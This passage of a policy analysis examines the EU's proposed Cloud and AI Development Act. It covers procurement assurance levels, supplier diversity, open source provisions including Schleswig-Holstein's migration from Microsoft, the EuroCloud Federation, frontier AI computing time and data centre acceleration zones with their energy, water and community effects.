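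The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Fiche 2* (2026), the Dutch government's assessment of CADA from June, describes four relevant plans:

- The government is revising its 2022 cloud policy, which treats most countries alike and therefore leaves a risk of access under foreign laws.
- Its digitalisation programme already uses the sovereignty criteria that the Commission developed for its own purchases.
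- It is exploring how to build a sovereign government cloud.
- It intends to allow only "sovereign alternatives" for generative AI in government, and is still working out the policy.

CADA threatens these plans to different degrees. Article 30 covers the procurement of cloud services, so it should not stop the state from building and running its own cloud. Criteria that give bidders points for sovereignty are also fairly safe if they relate to the service. Minimum requirements that exclude bidders are at greater risk, especially if they differ from CADA's levels.

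The generative AI policy is the clearest example of what Irion fears. A chatbot that helps librarians write event announcements would almost certainly be a level 1 service under CADA. A Dutch rule requiring it to be free of American control would go much further than level 1 does, and would apply to the whole government whether or not public order was at stake. If CADA sets the maximum that authorities may demand, that rule could be unlawful for chatbots bought as cloud services. Ministries could still run an openly available model on their own machines, but that takes money and expertise.

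The Dutch government nevertheless broadly supports CADA. Its account of Article 30 refers to awarding contracts at a "corresponding" assurance level, which does not settle whether a buyer may ask for a higher one. Hartholt (2026) reported in October, in *VNG en provincies vrezen gaten in Europese eisen voor soevereine cloud*, that the associations of Dutch municipalities and provinces want tougher requirements for sovereign cloud services than the proposal contains. The Netherlands could protect its plans by asking the other governments in the Council to add "at least" to Article 30(2).

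### Several suppliers by default

Warso and Irion want governments to buy from several suppliers by default, whereas Article 29 only requires them to consider it. Their recommendation addresses lock-in, which the assurance levels largely don't cover.

The city could use several suppliers in two ways. It could buy email from one company and file storage from another. A failure would then affect only part of its work, but the schools would still lose email if the email provider stopped. Or it could keep a copy of the same system ready on a second cloud. This protects against interruption much better, but the city has to pay for more storage, keep the copies synchronised and train staff on both systems. It may also have to avoid useful features that only one provider offers.

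A second working system is probably worth the expense for emergency dispatch, but a library website would usually need only a recent backup and a tested way to move the site. Recital 65 of the Commission's proposal reasonably calls for a decision based on the particular risks. But Article 29 puts this duty inside the public order assessment, so a city could buy all its level 1 services from one company without anyone considering an alternative.

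A workable default would require buyers to use several suppliers or explain why they don't. Procurement law similarly requires authorities to explain why they have not divided a large contract into parts, called lots. Authorities can also limit how many lots one bidder wins. Such limits apply equally to American and European companies, so they raise fewer legal problems than requiring level 3. Cities could probably still use them to reduce dependence even if CADA were a ceiling on assurance requirements, as the researchers warn it might be.

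The default should also cover the companies that the contracted suppliers rely on. If a Dutch email provider and a French storage provider both rent servers from Amazon, the city's two suppliers share a single point of failure. Two separate American clouds would protect against a technical fault, but not against American sanctions. Buyers would need to know which companies run the underlying services and where their owners are based.

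The cost of using several clouds should fall somewhat. From January 2027, the Data Act will ban charges for switching providers. When customers use two clouds at once, a provider may charge no more than its costs for transferring data between them. The extra staff and storage would remain expensive.

### Buying a service and running a public office

The legal scholar Andrii Paziuk has a different objection to CADA's purchasing rules. In *Procuring Sovereignty*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026), he argues that CADA treats the state mainly as a purchaser of qualified services, although a public authority is also an administrator that must keep performing its legal duties while it uses them.

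Suppose the city uses a cloud-based AI system to assess housing benefit claims. The provider is French, has no foreign owners and meets assurance level 4. The system wrongly rejects a claim, and the applicant asks why. If the city's staff cannot retrieve the reasons, correct the decision or pay the benefit by hand, the city has lost some of its ability to govern, and the provider's high assurance level does not help the applicant.

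Paziuk bases this criticism on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, in particular the rights to good administration (Article 41) and to an effective remedy (Article 47). He finds a gap in CADA concerning reasons, evidence, correction, intervention, continuity and exit, and proposes procurement and governance duties that would apply for the whole life of a service.

CADA arguably does not need to regulate all of this. National administrative law already requires authorities to explain many decisions, and EU data protection and AI law add safeguards for automated ones. Article 41 is also addressed to EU institutions, although the Court applies good administration as a general principle when national authorities implement EU law. But these duties help little in practice if the city's contract does not give it the records or controls it needs to meet them.

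The city could put much of Paziuk's proposal into its next tender. It could require the supplier to keep a record of each decision, let officials overrule the system, and provide the data in a form another system can read. It could also test once a year whether its staff can pay urgent claims without the software. CADA's assurance levels do not address most of these matters, and the requirements would apply to every bidder regardless of ownership. The city should therefore be free to demand them even under a strict reading of Article 30.

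## Using open source software and sharing public clouds

Customers can leave a supplier more easily if another company can run the same software. This is the main political argument for open source software, whose licence lets anyone inspect, change, copy and run it. With proprietary software, the customer only gets permission to use the program, and the owner decides who may see or change the source code.

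### What an open licence changes

Suppose the invented city's schools store their files in Nextcloud, an open source program hosted by a Dutch firm. If the firm doubled its price, the city could move the files and the program to a German host or to its own servers. It could hire a specialist to check the code for backdoors. If the developers dropped a feature the schools needed, the city could pay someone else to restore it. Recital 81 of the European Commission's proposal gives similar reasons for promoting open source, including easier audits and less vendor lock-in.

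An open licence does little to prevent foreign access, because that depends on who runs the servers, and Amazon can host open source software such as Nextcloud. The licence helps more if a foreign government tries to interrupt the service, because that government cannot easily take back a copy of the software the city already has. Someone in Europe would still have to maintain that copy.

Towns can also become locked in to a supplier of open source software. Most towns cannot maintain a large program themselves, so they pay a company to do it, often the one that wrote the code. That company may keep some features proprietary or put later versions under a stricter licence. The American company HashiCorp changed the licence for Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud systems, in this way in 2023. Other companies took the last open version and have developed it since as OpenTofu. The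 old licence allowed this, but they had to pay engineers, which a single city could hardly have afforded.

### What Articles 41 to 44 require

| Article | Binding | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| 41: "open source first" | The EU and governments "shall take the necessary measures to encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open source components | Whether a public body uses any |
| 42: sharing software | A public body that releases its own software as open source "shall do so using a catalogue or repository" linked to the EU's | Whether it releases the software |
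| 43: EU catalogue | The Commission "shall provide and maintain" a free catalogue | Whether a public body asks to connect its own catalogue |
| 44: network of open source offices | The Commission "shall establish" the network and convene it at least twice a year | Whether a country has such an office, and whether the office joins |

The offices in Article 44 are teams that advise public bodies on matters such as licences, security and procurement.

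According to the University of Amsterdam's summary, the IViR researchers consider this support "limited and largely optional", and the proposed Act's wording justifies that description. The phrase "open source first" appears in Article 41's title but not in its text. The article covers only a public body's "cloud and AI ecosystem or stack", so a word processor installed on a school laptop would probably fall outside it.

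Article 41's encouragement to buy open source must take into account functions, security, total cost and other "duly justified objective criteria". CNLL, the association of French open source companies, objects in its statement *European open source strategy* (2026) that the last phrase would let an authority justify almost any decision afterwards. But Article 41 does not require authorities to buy open source, so they would not need that phrase to buy something else.

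Article 42 is also weaker than it looks. Campaigners use the slogan "public money, public code" for the principle that software developed with public money should be free for everyone to use, but under Article 42 the city could pay for a new benefits program and keep the code secret. If the contractor kept the copyright, the article would not apply. The article might even discourage sharing slightly, because a city that publishes its code on a private site such as GitHub would have to make sure its repository was connected to the EU catalogue, and it could avoid that work by not publishing.

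Recital 84 refers to "obligations to conduct an open-source assessment and to make software available for reuse", but the articles contain neither obligation, and Recital 83 describes sharing as voluntary. According to CNLL, a draft that circulated in late May required authorities to make their software available, and the Commission weakened this requirement before 3 June. Recital 84 is therefore probably left over from an earlier version.

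CNLL points out that the catalogue in Article 43 already exists. It welcomes the network in Article 44, but notes that France effectively dismantled its own government open source office in early 2024. Article 44 would not oblige France to restore it.

### Making "open source first" binding

Warso and Irion recommend turning the duty to encourage open source into an "open source first" rule. CNLL describes a version in which authorities would have to buy open source software unless a documented, auditable assessment justified an exception. SUSE's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* calls a binding requirement the company's "big test" for the proposal. SUSE, which sells Linux and related services, and CNLL's members would gain business from such a rule.

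Their best evidence comes from France, where a 2016 law already directs authorities to "encourage" free software. CNLL says the law has had little effect in almost ten years. It cites the decision to host the Health Data Hub, a national collection of health data, on Microsoft's cloud, and the education ministry's large contracts with non-European software companies.

Italy is a less encouraging precedent for a binding rule. Its digital administration code lets authorities buy proprietary licences only if a comparison shows that neither open source nor existing public software would meet their needs. Italian authorities still buy Microsoft licences through national framework contracts. Some of those purchases may be justified, but a duty to compare is unlikely to change much if nobody checks the comparisons.

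The law firm Jones Day writes that CADA's open source principle poses "a structural challenge to proprietary-software business models". That is an exaggeration as long as CADA only encourages open source, but it would fairly describe a binding rule. Such a rule would also affect European companies. SAP, one of the two largest European cloud providers, sells mostly proprietary software, while Red Hat, a leading open source company, belongs to the American company IBM.

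An "open source first" rule is therefore a poor way to raise European providers' market share. The same neutrality makes the rule easier to defend under trade law, because American and European bidders would have to offer the same licence terms. Italy's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2010, when it upheld a Piedmont law that preferred free software. It held that being free is a legal characteristic of software and does not single out a particular technology or product.

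The more practical objection is that changing software costs money and disrupts work. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has replaced enough of its software to give some idea of how much.

### Schleswig-Holstein's move away from Microsoft

In April 2024 Schleswig-Holstein's state government decided to replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, an open source office suite, on about 30,000 computers. By December 2025 LibreOffice was the binding standard, and nearly 80% of workstations outside the tax administration used it, according to The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*. The state is also replacing SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, with Nextcloud.

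In a separate project, the state began moving email accounts in April 2025 from Microsoft's Exchange and Outlook to two open source programs, Open-Xchange and Thunderbird. A document from Schleswig-Holstein's parliament put the number of accounts at well over 29,000 while the work was still going on. Later slides on the website of DIHK, the umbrella organisation of German chambers of commerce, give a total of 41,500 mailboxes and 2,000 incidents, or about one incident for every 21 mailboxes. They also show that change managers, who help staff adapt to new systems, worked more than 16,000 hours between January and August 2025, equivalent to roughly 15 people working full time.

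The state's digital ministry expected to save over €15 million in licence costs in 2026 and a similar amount in later years, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The ministry compared this with one-off spending of €9 million in 2026, which the savings would cover in about seven months. The comparison understates the project's cost, because it leaves out what the state spent before 2026 and seems to ignore the hours staff lost while learning the new programs. Even if the true cost were twice as high, the state would recover it in little more than a year.

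The remaining 20% of workstations are harder to convert because some specialist applications only work with Word or Excel. Kianusch Stender, a state parliamentarian for the opposition SPD, said that far fewer than 80% of employees could use the new software properly. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported in October on a study in which 49% of state employees rated the change positively. That is a respectable result for a compulsory change, though it leaves about half the staff indifferent or unhappy.

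Schleswig-Holstein has only begun to replace Windows itself. In September, heise online (2026) reported that the state chancellery in Kiel had moved more than 200 employees to Linux.

Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans to move more than 50,000 employees to open source systems together with a neighbouring state, according to taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026). In Switzerland, Zurich's city administration compared Microsoft 365 with openDesk, a German open source package, and consulted Schleswig-Holstein about its experience (Stadt Zürich, 2026). Munich is often cited as a warning because it had moved about 15,000 computers to Linux by 2013, but its council voted in 2017 to return to Windows.

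Schleswig-Holstein's experience suggests that the timing of an "open source first" rule matters as much as its strictness. Even with strong political support, the state took about 20 months from the decision to reach 80%. A rule that applied only when the city renewed its office software would come too late if its benefits program could produce letters only in Word. The city would have to require open formats when it bought the benefits program, perhaps years earlier.

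Even if Article 41 used a stronger verb, it would not cover much of what Schleswig-Holstein has done, because that work concerns desktop software. Lawmakers who want similar results would have to widen the article's scope. They could also move the assessment mentioned in Recital 84 into Article 41 and require authorities to publish it whenever they buy or renew a major system. A town with one IT manager could then start from a larger city's assessment.

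### The EuroCloud Federation

Articles 34 to 36 of CADA cover computers that public bodies already own. They would create a European public sector cloud federation, the EuroCloud Federation, through which public bodies could use each other's data centres and cloud services. Techzine, a technology news site, describes it as a way to pool unused capacity and says it sounds like a good starting point.

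Membership is voluntary and open to EU institutions and agencies and to national, regional and local public bodies, but not to private companies. A city would apply to the European Commission and would not need its national government to join. The Commission would run a catalogue of what members offer and a platform for allocating computing power, storage and network resources.

If a regional government had servers that were idle at night, for example, a city could use them to process its tax bills. The region would first have to show the Commission that it met the conditions for sharing, including adequate security.

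Under Recital 73, sharing should normally be free, but the region could recover the additional costs. Suppose its data centre costs €2 million a year, and letting the city use a tenth of it adds €30,000 for staff, security and access controls. The region could charge the city €30,000, but not €200,000, a tenth of the total cost. The city would get spare capacity cheaply, but the region would have no financial reason to build more than it needs. The Federation would therefore be better at using idle servers than at creating a public alternative to the hyperscalers.

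The limit on fees helps keep sharing outside procurement law. In a 2012 case from Lecce, the EU's Court of Justice held that an agreement between public bodies can be a public contract even if the payment only covers costs. Article 35 avoids this by stating that the fee is not a "pecuniary interest", the legal term for payment under a public contract. The city could therefore use the region's servers without holding a tender.

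Members would also pay the Commission for running the Federation. If the EU budget covered the initial costs, members would have to repay that money within three years. The Commission would set individual fees later. If it divided a €5 million bill equally, 500 members would pay €10,000 each, but 20 members would pay €250,000 each, so small authorities might reasonably wait for others to join first.

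### Sharing capacity that a public body rents

According to the University of Amsterdam, the IViR researchers ask how organisations can share cloud services if they rent the infrastructure. Under Article 35(1), they cannot, because the body that shares a service must own the hardware and provide the service, either directly or through a legal entity it controls. A city that rents all its servers from Amazon could join the Federation and use other members' capacity, but it could not offer any of its own.

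According to Recital 70, the conditions are meant to stop a private provider from gaining an advantage over its competitors. If the city could pass its Amazon servers on to 50 neighbouring towns without a tender, Amazon would gain 50 customers without competing for them. Towns that want to rent together can already do so lawfully by holding one tender that names them all as users, and CADA's joint purchasing would give them another way.

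The ownership test still leaves some awkward cases. CADA uses the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of hardware, which is electronic equipment that processes, stores or transmits data. A city that owns its servers but keeps them in a private company's building could therefore probably share them. If the city leased the same servers, the leasing company would usually still own them, so the city would fail the test.

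The sharing rules also suit jointly owned public providers poorly. Under Recital 71, the intermediate entity must have no direct private capital, and more than 80% of its activities must be tasks from the body that shares the service. Dataport, which runs IT systems for Schleswig-Holstein, Hamburg and several other German states, does not do 80% of its work for any one of them. It could probably join as a public body in its own right, but it would be simpler to let several owners meet the 80% test together, as procurement law already does.

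The researchers' question therefore has a clear answer, but it does not help most public bodies that have already moved to a commercial cloud. They could borrow capacity, but only from public bodies that kept their own machines.

Article 35 requires the Federation's hardware to be publicly owned but does not restrict where its software comes from. CADA's assurance levels cover software and not hardware, but the assurance requirements in Article 30 apply to authorities that "procure" cloud services, and Recital 73 puts sharing outside procurement. A city could apparently run its emergency dispatch system on a neighbour's servers, using American software that no auditor had examined. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a shared service to have the same assurance level the city would need if it bought the service.

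## Funding AI projects and building data centres

Public bodies can choose European cloud services only if European companies can supply them. Articles 3 to 15 of CADA are meant to increase that supply by supporting cloud and AI projects and by making data centres quicker to build.

### Eight grand challenges

CADA would set up a Cloud Leadership Initiative and an AI Leadership Initiative, two programmes to develop the technology and promote its use. The Commission and national governments would run them, partly through bodies such as EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers. In Annex I, the European Commission lists eight "grand challenges" for the programmes:

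1. more efficient and secure data centres;
2. complete European "cloud stacks", from the servers to the AI tools that run on them;
3. frontier AI, meaning models that approach or exceed the state of the art;
4. physical AI, for robots, drones and vehicles;
5. industrial AI, for sectors such as manufacturing, energy and health;
6. industrial models that companies train together without revealing their data to each other;
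7. a platform for running large numbers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence;
8. AI for public services.

Only the first challenge has numerical targets. One is an average power usage effectiveness of 1.15, so cooling and other overheads would use 15 units of electricity for every 100 the computers use. The other is to raise average server use towards 50% of capacity.

The second challenge is the most relevant to digital autonomy. It includes building AI servers with chips designed and made in the EU, which would reduce the dependence on foreign hardware that the assurance levels do not account for.

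Every country would also have to set up Experience and Acceleration Centres for AI, based on its existing digital innovation hubs, to help small companies and public bodies adopt AI. Their tasks would include putting organisations in touch with European providers. Within a year of CADA's entry into force, governments would need national cloud and AI strategies that follow an "AI first" principle. Under this principle, organisations should consider what AI could do for them, and its risks, when they review how they work.

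### Computing time for frontier AI

The Commission could recognise a frontier AI project as a priority project if it does pioneering work, at least three member states take part, and those states pool computing time for it. Only a European digital infrastructure consortium (a legal form for joint projects between countries) or another body eligible for EU funding could run it. Article 8 has no ownership test of its own, although EU funding programmes can exclude foreign-controlled companies from sensitive projects.

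The EU would then have to contribute at least as much computing time as the countries. If three governments each gave 2 million hours on AI chips, the EU would add at least 6 million, for a total of at least 12 million. But this applies only if the EU has enough time available in its share of the EuroHPC machines. If it had just 4 million hours left, the project would get 10 million.

For comparison, Meta reported using about 31 million chip hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and leading companies have since used far more. Matching could therefore help a research project, but a European rival to the best American models would need much larger contributions. For industrial, physical and public-sector AI, the EU and governments need only "endeavour" to provide enough computing time.

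### What money is attached

The articles do not give the initiatives their own budget. Under Article 6, they "may be supported" by existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, which funds research, and the Digital Europe programme. From 2028, support would depend on the EU's next seven-year budget. Governments and private investors may also contribute. The Commission plans 25 staff for CADA, 15 of whom would move from existing posts.

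Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) puts the investment needed for the data centre expansion at about €200 billion, most of it private. Private investors will build for the customers who pay most reliably. European chips and open cloud software are riskier and would depend more on public money, which CADA does not guarantee.

### Growth and its side effects

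The IViR researchers think this part of the proposal focuses too heavily on growth and AI's potential benefits. According to the University of Amsterdam, they think it gives too little attention to fundamental rights, employment, local communities and the environment, and they want stronger safeguards for transparency and participation.

The criticism is weakest on the environment, since the first grand challenge is largely about saving energy. The articles provide for training and a common curriculum but include nothing for people whose jobs AI replaces, though a recital mentions an AI Observatory that should follow changes in the labour market. The recitals name three forums for advice, two of which are industrial alliances, and the articles give residents and workers no role in choosing projects.

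The best reply is that other laws already cover many of these risks, so a support programme does not need to repeat their rules. The EU's AI Act regulates dangerous uses of AI, and data protection and employment law still apply.

However, governments must decide which uses of AI to promote. Article 7 lists eight things a national strategy must contain, and none is an assessment of who might lose from adopting AI. Governments must review their strategies at least every three years using performance indicators, but CADA does not specify which ones. If a government counted only how many authorities use AI, the invented city's benefits system would improve the national results even if it wrongly rejected more claims than the staff had. Lawmakers could easily fix this by requiring the strategies to also measure AI's effects on jobs and the quality of decisions.

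### From a disused site to a permit

Suppose a company wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre on the site of a closed power station near the city.

The national government would first have to include the site in a data centre acceleration zone. Every country where companies are building data centre capacity must designate at least one zone within six months of CADA entering into force. The government must consider the available electricity, network connections, possible uses for waste heat, environmental effects, and whether it can reuse developed land instead of building on open countryside. The old power station would be a good candidate because it probably has a strong grid connection.

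The government would then carry out the necessary environmental and planning assessments and issue an "aggregated baseline permit" for the whole zone. The company would need further permits only for matters the baseline permit does not cover, such as those specific to its own installation. Throughout the project, it could ask a single information point for help with all the authorisations, instead of dealing with the planning, water and environmental authorities on its own.

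Authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on the company's permits after it submits a comprehensive application. Article 13 does not specify what happens if they miss the deadline. If national law has a special status for projects of high national importance, the data centre would have to get the highest status available.

The baseline permit would not guarantee a data centre electricity, because Recital 41 of the European Commission's proposal excludes grid connection permits from it. Grid connections can be the slowest part of a project. The energy think tank Ember estimated in 2025 that data centres in Europe's main hubs wait an average of seven to ten years for one. CADA addresses this mostly through planning. Governments would analyse the zones' energy needs, and grid operators would have to consider the results in their development plans. Jones Day writes that CADA introduces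 "priority grid connections" for sustainable projects, but Articles 10 to 15 do not give data centres a right to be connected ahead of other applicants.

CADA uses the term "strategic project" in two ways. Under Article 13, every data centre in a zone automatically counts as strategic for the purposes of a separate EU law on faster environmental assessments, which the Commission proposed in 2025. Under Article 14, the Commission can also designate individual data centres as strategic projects if they meet at least two of five criteria:

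- they directly support essential public services, such as healthcare or education;
- they are highly sustainable or innovative;
- they help keep the electricity grid stable;
- they use chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU;
- they address a major shortage of computing capacity and contribute significantly to the local economy.

Designation would last for the project's expected lifetime, although the Commission could withdraw it if the project stopped meeting the criteria. According to the recitals, strategic projects should receive support from EU programmes, and governments may support them within the limits of state aid law.

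### Three times as much capacity

The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. This would require growth of about 25% a year over five years, or 17% over seven. The target appears in the explanatory memorandum but not in Articles 10 to 15, so no government would have to contribute a particular amount.

Those articles do not give a starting figure either. As a rough guide, McKinsey estimated in 2024 that data-centre demand in Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland, would grow from about 10 gigawatts in 2023 to 35 gigawatts in 2030. If the EU started from roughly 10 gigawatts, tripling would add 20, and €200 billion would pay for them at €10 billion per gigawatt. That is probably enough for the buildings and electrical equipment but not for the AI chips, most of which would come from American companies.

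Balanced Economy Project's *Ireland is the cautionary tale for Europe’s Cloud and AI Development Act* cites the Dutch think tank Leitmotiv to argue that the Commission does not know how much capacity the EU has, and asks how anyone can triple an unknown quantity. The Commission ordered a study in 2024 to quantify existing capacity and future demand (European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026)). Article 15 would require the Commission to keep monitoring both, along with the gap between them.

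Whether there is a shortage is also disputed. Leitmotiv found that Dutch data centres use only about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved, according to *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power. SOMO adds that Digital Realty, an American data centre company, reports average occupancy of 69% at its EU sites, and as little as 6.1% at some.

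These figures are good evidence of waste, but they do not rule out a shortage. A data centre fills up over several years and keeps some electricity in reserve, and an old building may be unable to cool modern AI chips. Empty space in one city is also of limited use to a customer who needs a fast response in another. Still, using existing buildings better would be cheaper than building new ones. If servers now run at 25% of their potential on average, reaching the Commission's target of 50% would double the work they do without new data centres.

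### Who would own and rent the new data centres

According to the University of Amsterdam, the researchers believe more data centres do not guarantee more autonomy. Vogiatzoglou says providers and developers from outside the EU "would retain a strong foothold".

The text supports her point, since no provision in Articles 10 to 14 sets conditions on who owns a data centre. An American company could build in an acceleration zone, get its permits within a year and benefit from the faster environmental assessments. Its data centre could also become a strategic project under Article 14, for example by hosting hospital systems and using innovative cooling. The criterion on European chips favours European manufacturers, but an American owner could meet it by buying their chips.

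The Commission would still have some discretion, because under Article 14 it "may" designate a project but does not have to. Under Recital 42, strategic projects should address a market failure, avoid replacing private finance and bring clear benefits to the EU. A large American company that can easily pay for its own data centre might not meet these criteria. But the recital concerns financial need, not foreign control, and it has no effect on the zones.

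Non-European companies are also likely to use these opportunities. SOMO quotes the Commission's statement that the expansion of EU data centre capacity "is driven by non-European [cloud service providers]" because of their scale and access to finance.

Preventing American companies from owning data centres would not solve the problem, because they also rent a great deal of space. Co-location companies build data centres and lease them out, and according to the impact assessment they often choose large technology companies as tenants "to obtain a quicker return on investment". SOMO cites a McKinsey projection that large technology companies will account for 65% of European data centre demand by 2028.

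SOMO examined five co-location companies with many planned sites in Europe. Three are American: Digital Realty, Equinix and CyrusOne. The fourth, Merlin Properties, is Spanish, but Meta reportedly rents space in three of its data centres. The fifth, DATA4, is based in France, but Bermuda-registered Brookfield Infrastructure has all the voting rights despite holding a 19% stake.

Some of SOMO's evidence is weaker. It stresses that American investment managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard are among the largest shareholders, but they hold small stakes in thousands of companies on behalf of savers, which does not usually give them control. The evidence about tenants is more important. A Dutch example shows how little influence public authorities may have over them. Local authorities asked companies that wanted building permits, including Equinix, to reserve some server space for Dutch and European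 companies and governments. Equinix refused, and its Dutch director said the company would not change its business model.

Under CADA, such a request might become even harder to enforce. Article 11 requires governments to ensure that companies get access to resources in the zones on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". This could help a small European provider if a hyperscaler tried to reserve all the electricity in a zone. But American-owned companies could cite the same wording to challenge a rule that reserved space for European competitors.

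More computing capacity is probably necessary for European autonomy, although it does not determine who benefits. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes computing capacity and cloud services as consecutive stages of the same value chain. A European provider cannot grow without somewhere to put its servers, and CADA's assurance levels generally require equipment to be in the EU.

European providers have about 15% of the cloud market. If they used the same share of 100 units of capacity today, they would have 15 units. If total capacity tripled to 300 units and their share stayed the same, they would have 45. Their business would grow a lot, but Europe would be as dependent as before. To reach the Commission's goal of a 30% share, they would need 90 units, so they would have to win 75 of the 200 new ones. That is 37.5%, two and a half times their current share.

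Nothing in Articles 10 to 15 would bring about such a change. They do not mention the assurance levels, although they could easily support that part of the law. For example, the Commission could favour strategic projects that set aside space for services recognised at level 3 or 4. Article 15 could also require it to record who owns the new capacity and who rents it. Under the current draft, the Commission could report that the EU had tripled its capacity without finding out whether European providers had received any of it.

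### Conditions on energy and water

The researchers' other main objection is that CADA does not adequately protect sustainability and local communities. Most of its environmental rules specify what governments should consider but let governments set the limits.

Article 11, for example, requires governments to use indicators from existing EU rules "when setting sustainability requirements" for data centres in a zone. These indicators cover matters such as energy, water, waste heat and renewable power. A government could use them to cap the water a data centre consumes, but it could also set no cap, because the article determines how governments measure sustainability and does not require any particular level of it.

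The energy analysis for each zone has a similar weakness. It must cover greenhouse gas emissions, and governments must review it at least every three years, but the duty applies only "where appropriate to facilitate the development of acceleration zones". The analysis helps the grid prepare for data centres, but Article 10 does not require a government to reduce or cancel a zone if the analysis shows that emissions would rise sharply.

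The efficiency target in the first grand challenge would help, but not nearly enough to offset the expansion. If average power usage effectiveness improved from 1.4 to 1.15, data centres would need about 18% less electricity to run the same computers. If the computers' electricity use tripled, total consumption would still grow to about 2.5 times its original level.

The source of that electricity is uncertain too. According to SOMO, the Digital Realty executive who chairs the European Data Centre Association said in June that renewable and nuclear energy could not meet the tripling target, and that Europe should use fossil fuels if necessary. Earlier that month, the association had welcomed CADA as "an important step" (EUDCA (2026)).

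Other laws may provide some of the missing protection. Annelieke Mooij of Tilburg Law School points out in *The effectiveness of the Cloud and AI Development Act regarding data centres* that the proposal is part of a broader EU strategy. EU rules on water, habitats and environmental assessment would still apply, and the Commission has been preparing a separate package on data centres' energy efficiency.

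The law on faster environmental assessments contains a special "toolbox" for strategic projects, and how much scrutiny a data centre receives will depend partly on what lawmakers put in it. They could therefore approve CADA's fast track before settling the safeguards in other laws.

National governments often combine faster procedures with stricter conditions. Slaughter and May's *Power and Place*, a legal guide to data centre projects in Europe, describes new fast-track routes in France, Spain, Portugal and Italy alongside tighter obligations on the projects that use them. CADA would make faster procedures compulsory but leave many of the conditions to each government. Governments would then have an incentive to keep conditions light, since a company can choose the country with the fewest.

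The Dutch government broadly supports CADA, but in October it also called for stricter European rules on data centres' energy and water use and for clearer information on how much load they put on the electricity grid (Hartholt (2026), in *Kabinet wil strengere Europese regels voor datacenters*).

### What residents can influence

SOMO's claim that data centres in the zones would bypass environmental assessment and community consultation is too strong. Article 13 requires governments to complete all necessary assessments before they issue the baseline permit, and EU law on environmental assessment gives the public a right to comment.

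The problem is more about timing. People living near the old power station could comment when the government planned the zone, perhaps years before they knew which company would come, how much water it would use or how loud its cooling equipment would be. By the time they found out, the baseline permit might already have settled many of the questions they cared about. Early consultation has advantages, because the government can still choose another site, but it works well only if residents can comment again on the actual building.

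CADA does not clearly give residents that chance. Article 10 requires governments to involve public authorities and the operators of electricity and telecoms networks when they designate a zone, but it does not mention residents. Under Article 12, the single information point's possible tasks include giving the public information "with the aim of increasing public acceptance". This treats residents as people to persuade rather than people who might have good reasons to change the plan.

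They may also lack the facts they need. The Brussels Times' *'More and more data centres in Belgium' under latest EU plans* cites an investigation which found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had secured a provision in EU law that keeps environmental information about individual data centres secret from the public. Article 11 uses indicators from the same regulation, so a government could base its conditions on a data centre's water use while the neighbours had no right under that regulation to see the figures.

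Weak participation could also slow down the expansion it is supposed to help, because a developer who gets a permit in 12 months may then spend three years in court. In *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*, Wade (2026) reports that thousands of people marched in Dublin in early November to demand a moratorium on large new data centres, and that campaigners held protests in other European cities. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to AI Policy Bulletin (2026). Salvatore d'Ambrosio argues in the same publication that CADA should give towns a voice, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce.

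### The Irish experience

Ireland is the country most often cited as a warning in this debate, because it has already had the growth in data centres that the Commission wants. Its Central Statistics Office reports that data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, compared with about 18% for all urban homes. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, also gives the 22% figure but calls it a share of "grid capacity", when it is a share of consumption.

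The group also says that the industry employs less than 1% of Irish workers, which would be fewer than 28,000 of about 2.8 million. The figure is plausible, since a data centre needs many builders for a short time but few permanent staff. It excludes the thousands of people whom Google, Microsoft and others employ in Irish offices, but those jobs do not necessarily depend on having the data centres nearby.

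Data centres have probably raised household energy costs. A study for Friends of the Earth Ireland and Beyond Fossil Fuels estimated that they added €715 million between 2015 and 2023, or about €360 per household (roughly €40 a year). This estimate comes from a model commissioned by opponents of the expansion, so it is less certain than the electricity figures. But according to SOMO, the Commission itself acknowledges that acceleration zones could raise electricity prices.

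Ireland's experience is only a rough guide to what might happen across Europe, because Ireland has a small grid with limited connections to other countries and most of its data centres are around Dublin. CADA aims to spread data centres more evenly and to plan the grid in advance, which might avoid some of Ireland's difficulties.

Ireland has also introduced conditions that CADA lacks. In December 2025 its energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand. After a transition period, they must also cover at least 80% of their annual electricity use with additional renewable power from Ireland. CADA would allow other governments to set the same conditions but would not require them to.

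Ireland's experience is even more relevant to autonomy, because it shows that hosting data centres does not by itself give a country control. Ireland has far more data centre capacity for its size than most of Europe, and American companies built much of it for their own use. This has brought tax revenue and investment, but has not made Irish public bodies noticeably less dependent on American providers.

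### Why data centres should come first

According to the University of Amsterdam, the researchers doubt that the proposal convincingly justifies giving data centres priority over other users of energy, water, land and the electricity grid. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, about as much as 250,000 homes that each use 3,500 kilowatt-hours. A region with little spare grid capacity might have to choose between that data centre and new housing, a railway or a factory switching from gas to electricity.

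In the recitals, the European Commission gives four main reasons for supporting data centres:

- Capacity is concentrated in a few hubs, so companies elsewhere face higher costs and slower connections.
- More capacity in Europe would reduce dependence on foreign infrastructure.
- Data centres can bring investment and jobs, especially if they fit local needs.
- They can help the climate by supporting smarter electricity grids, cleaner transport and the use of renewable energy.

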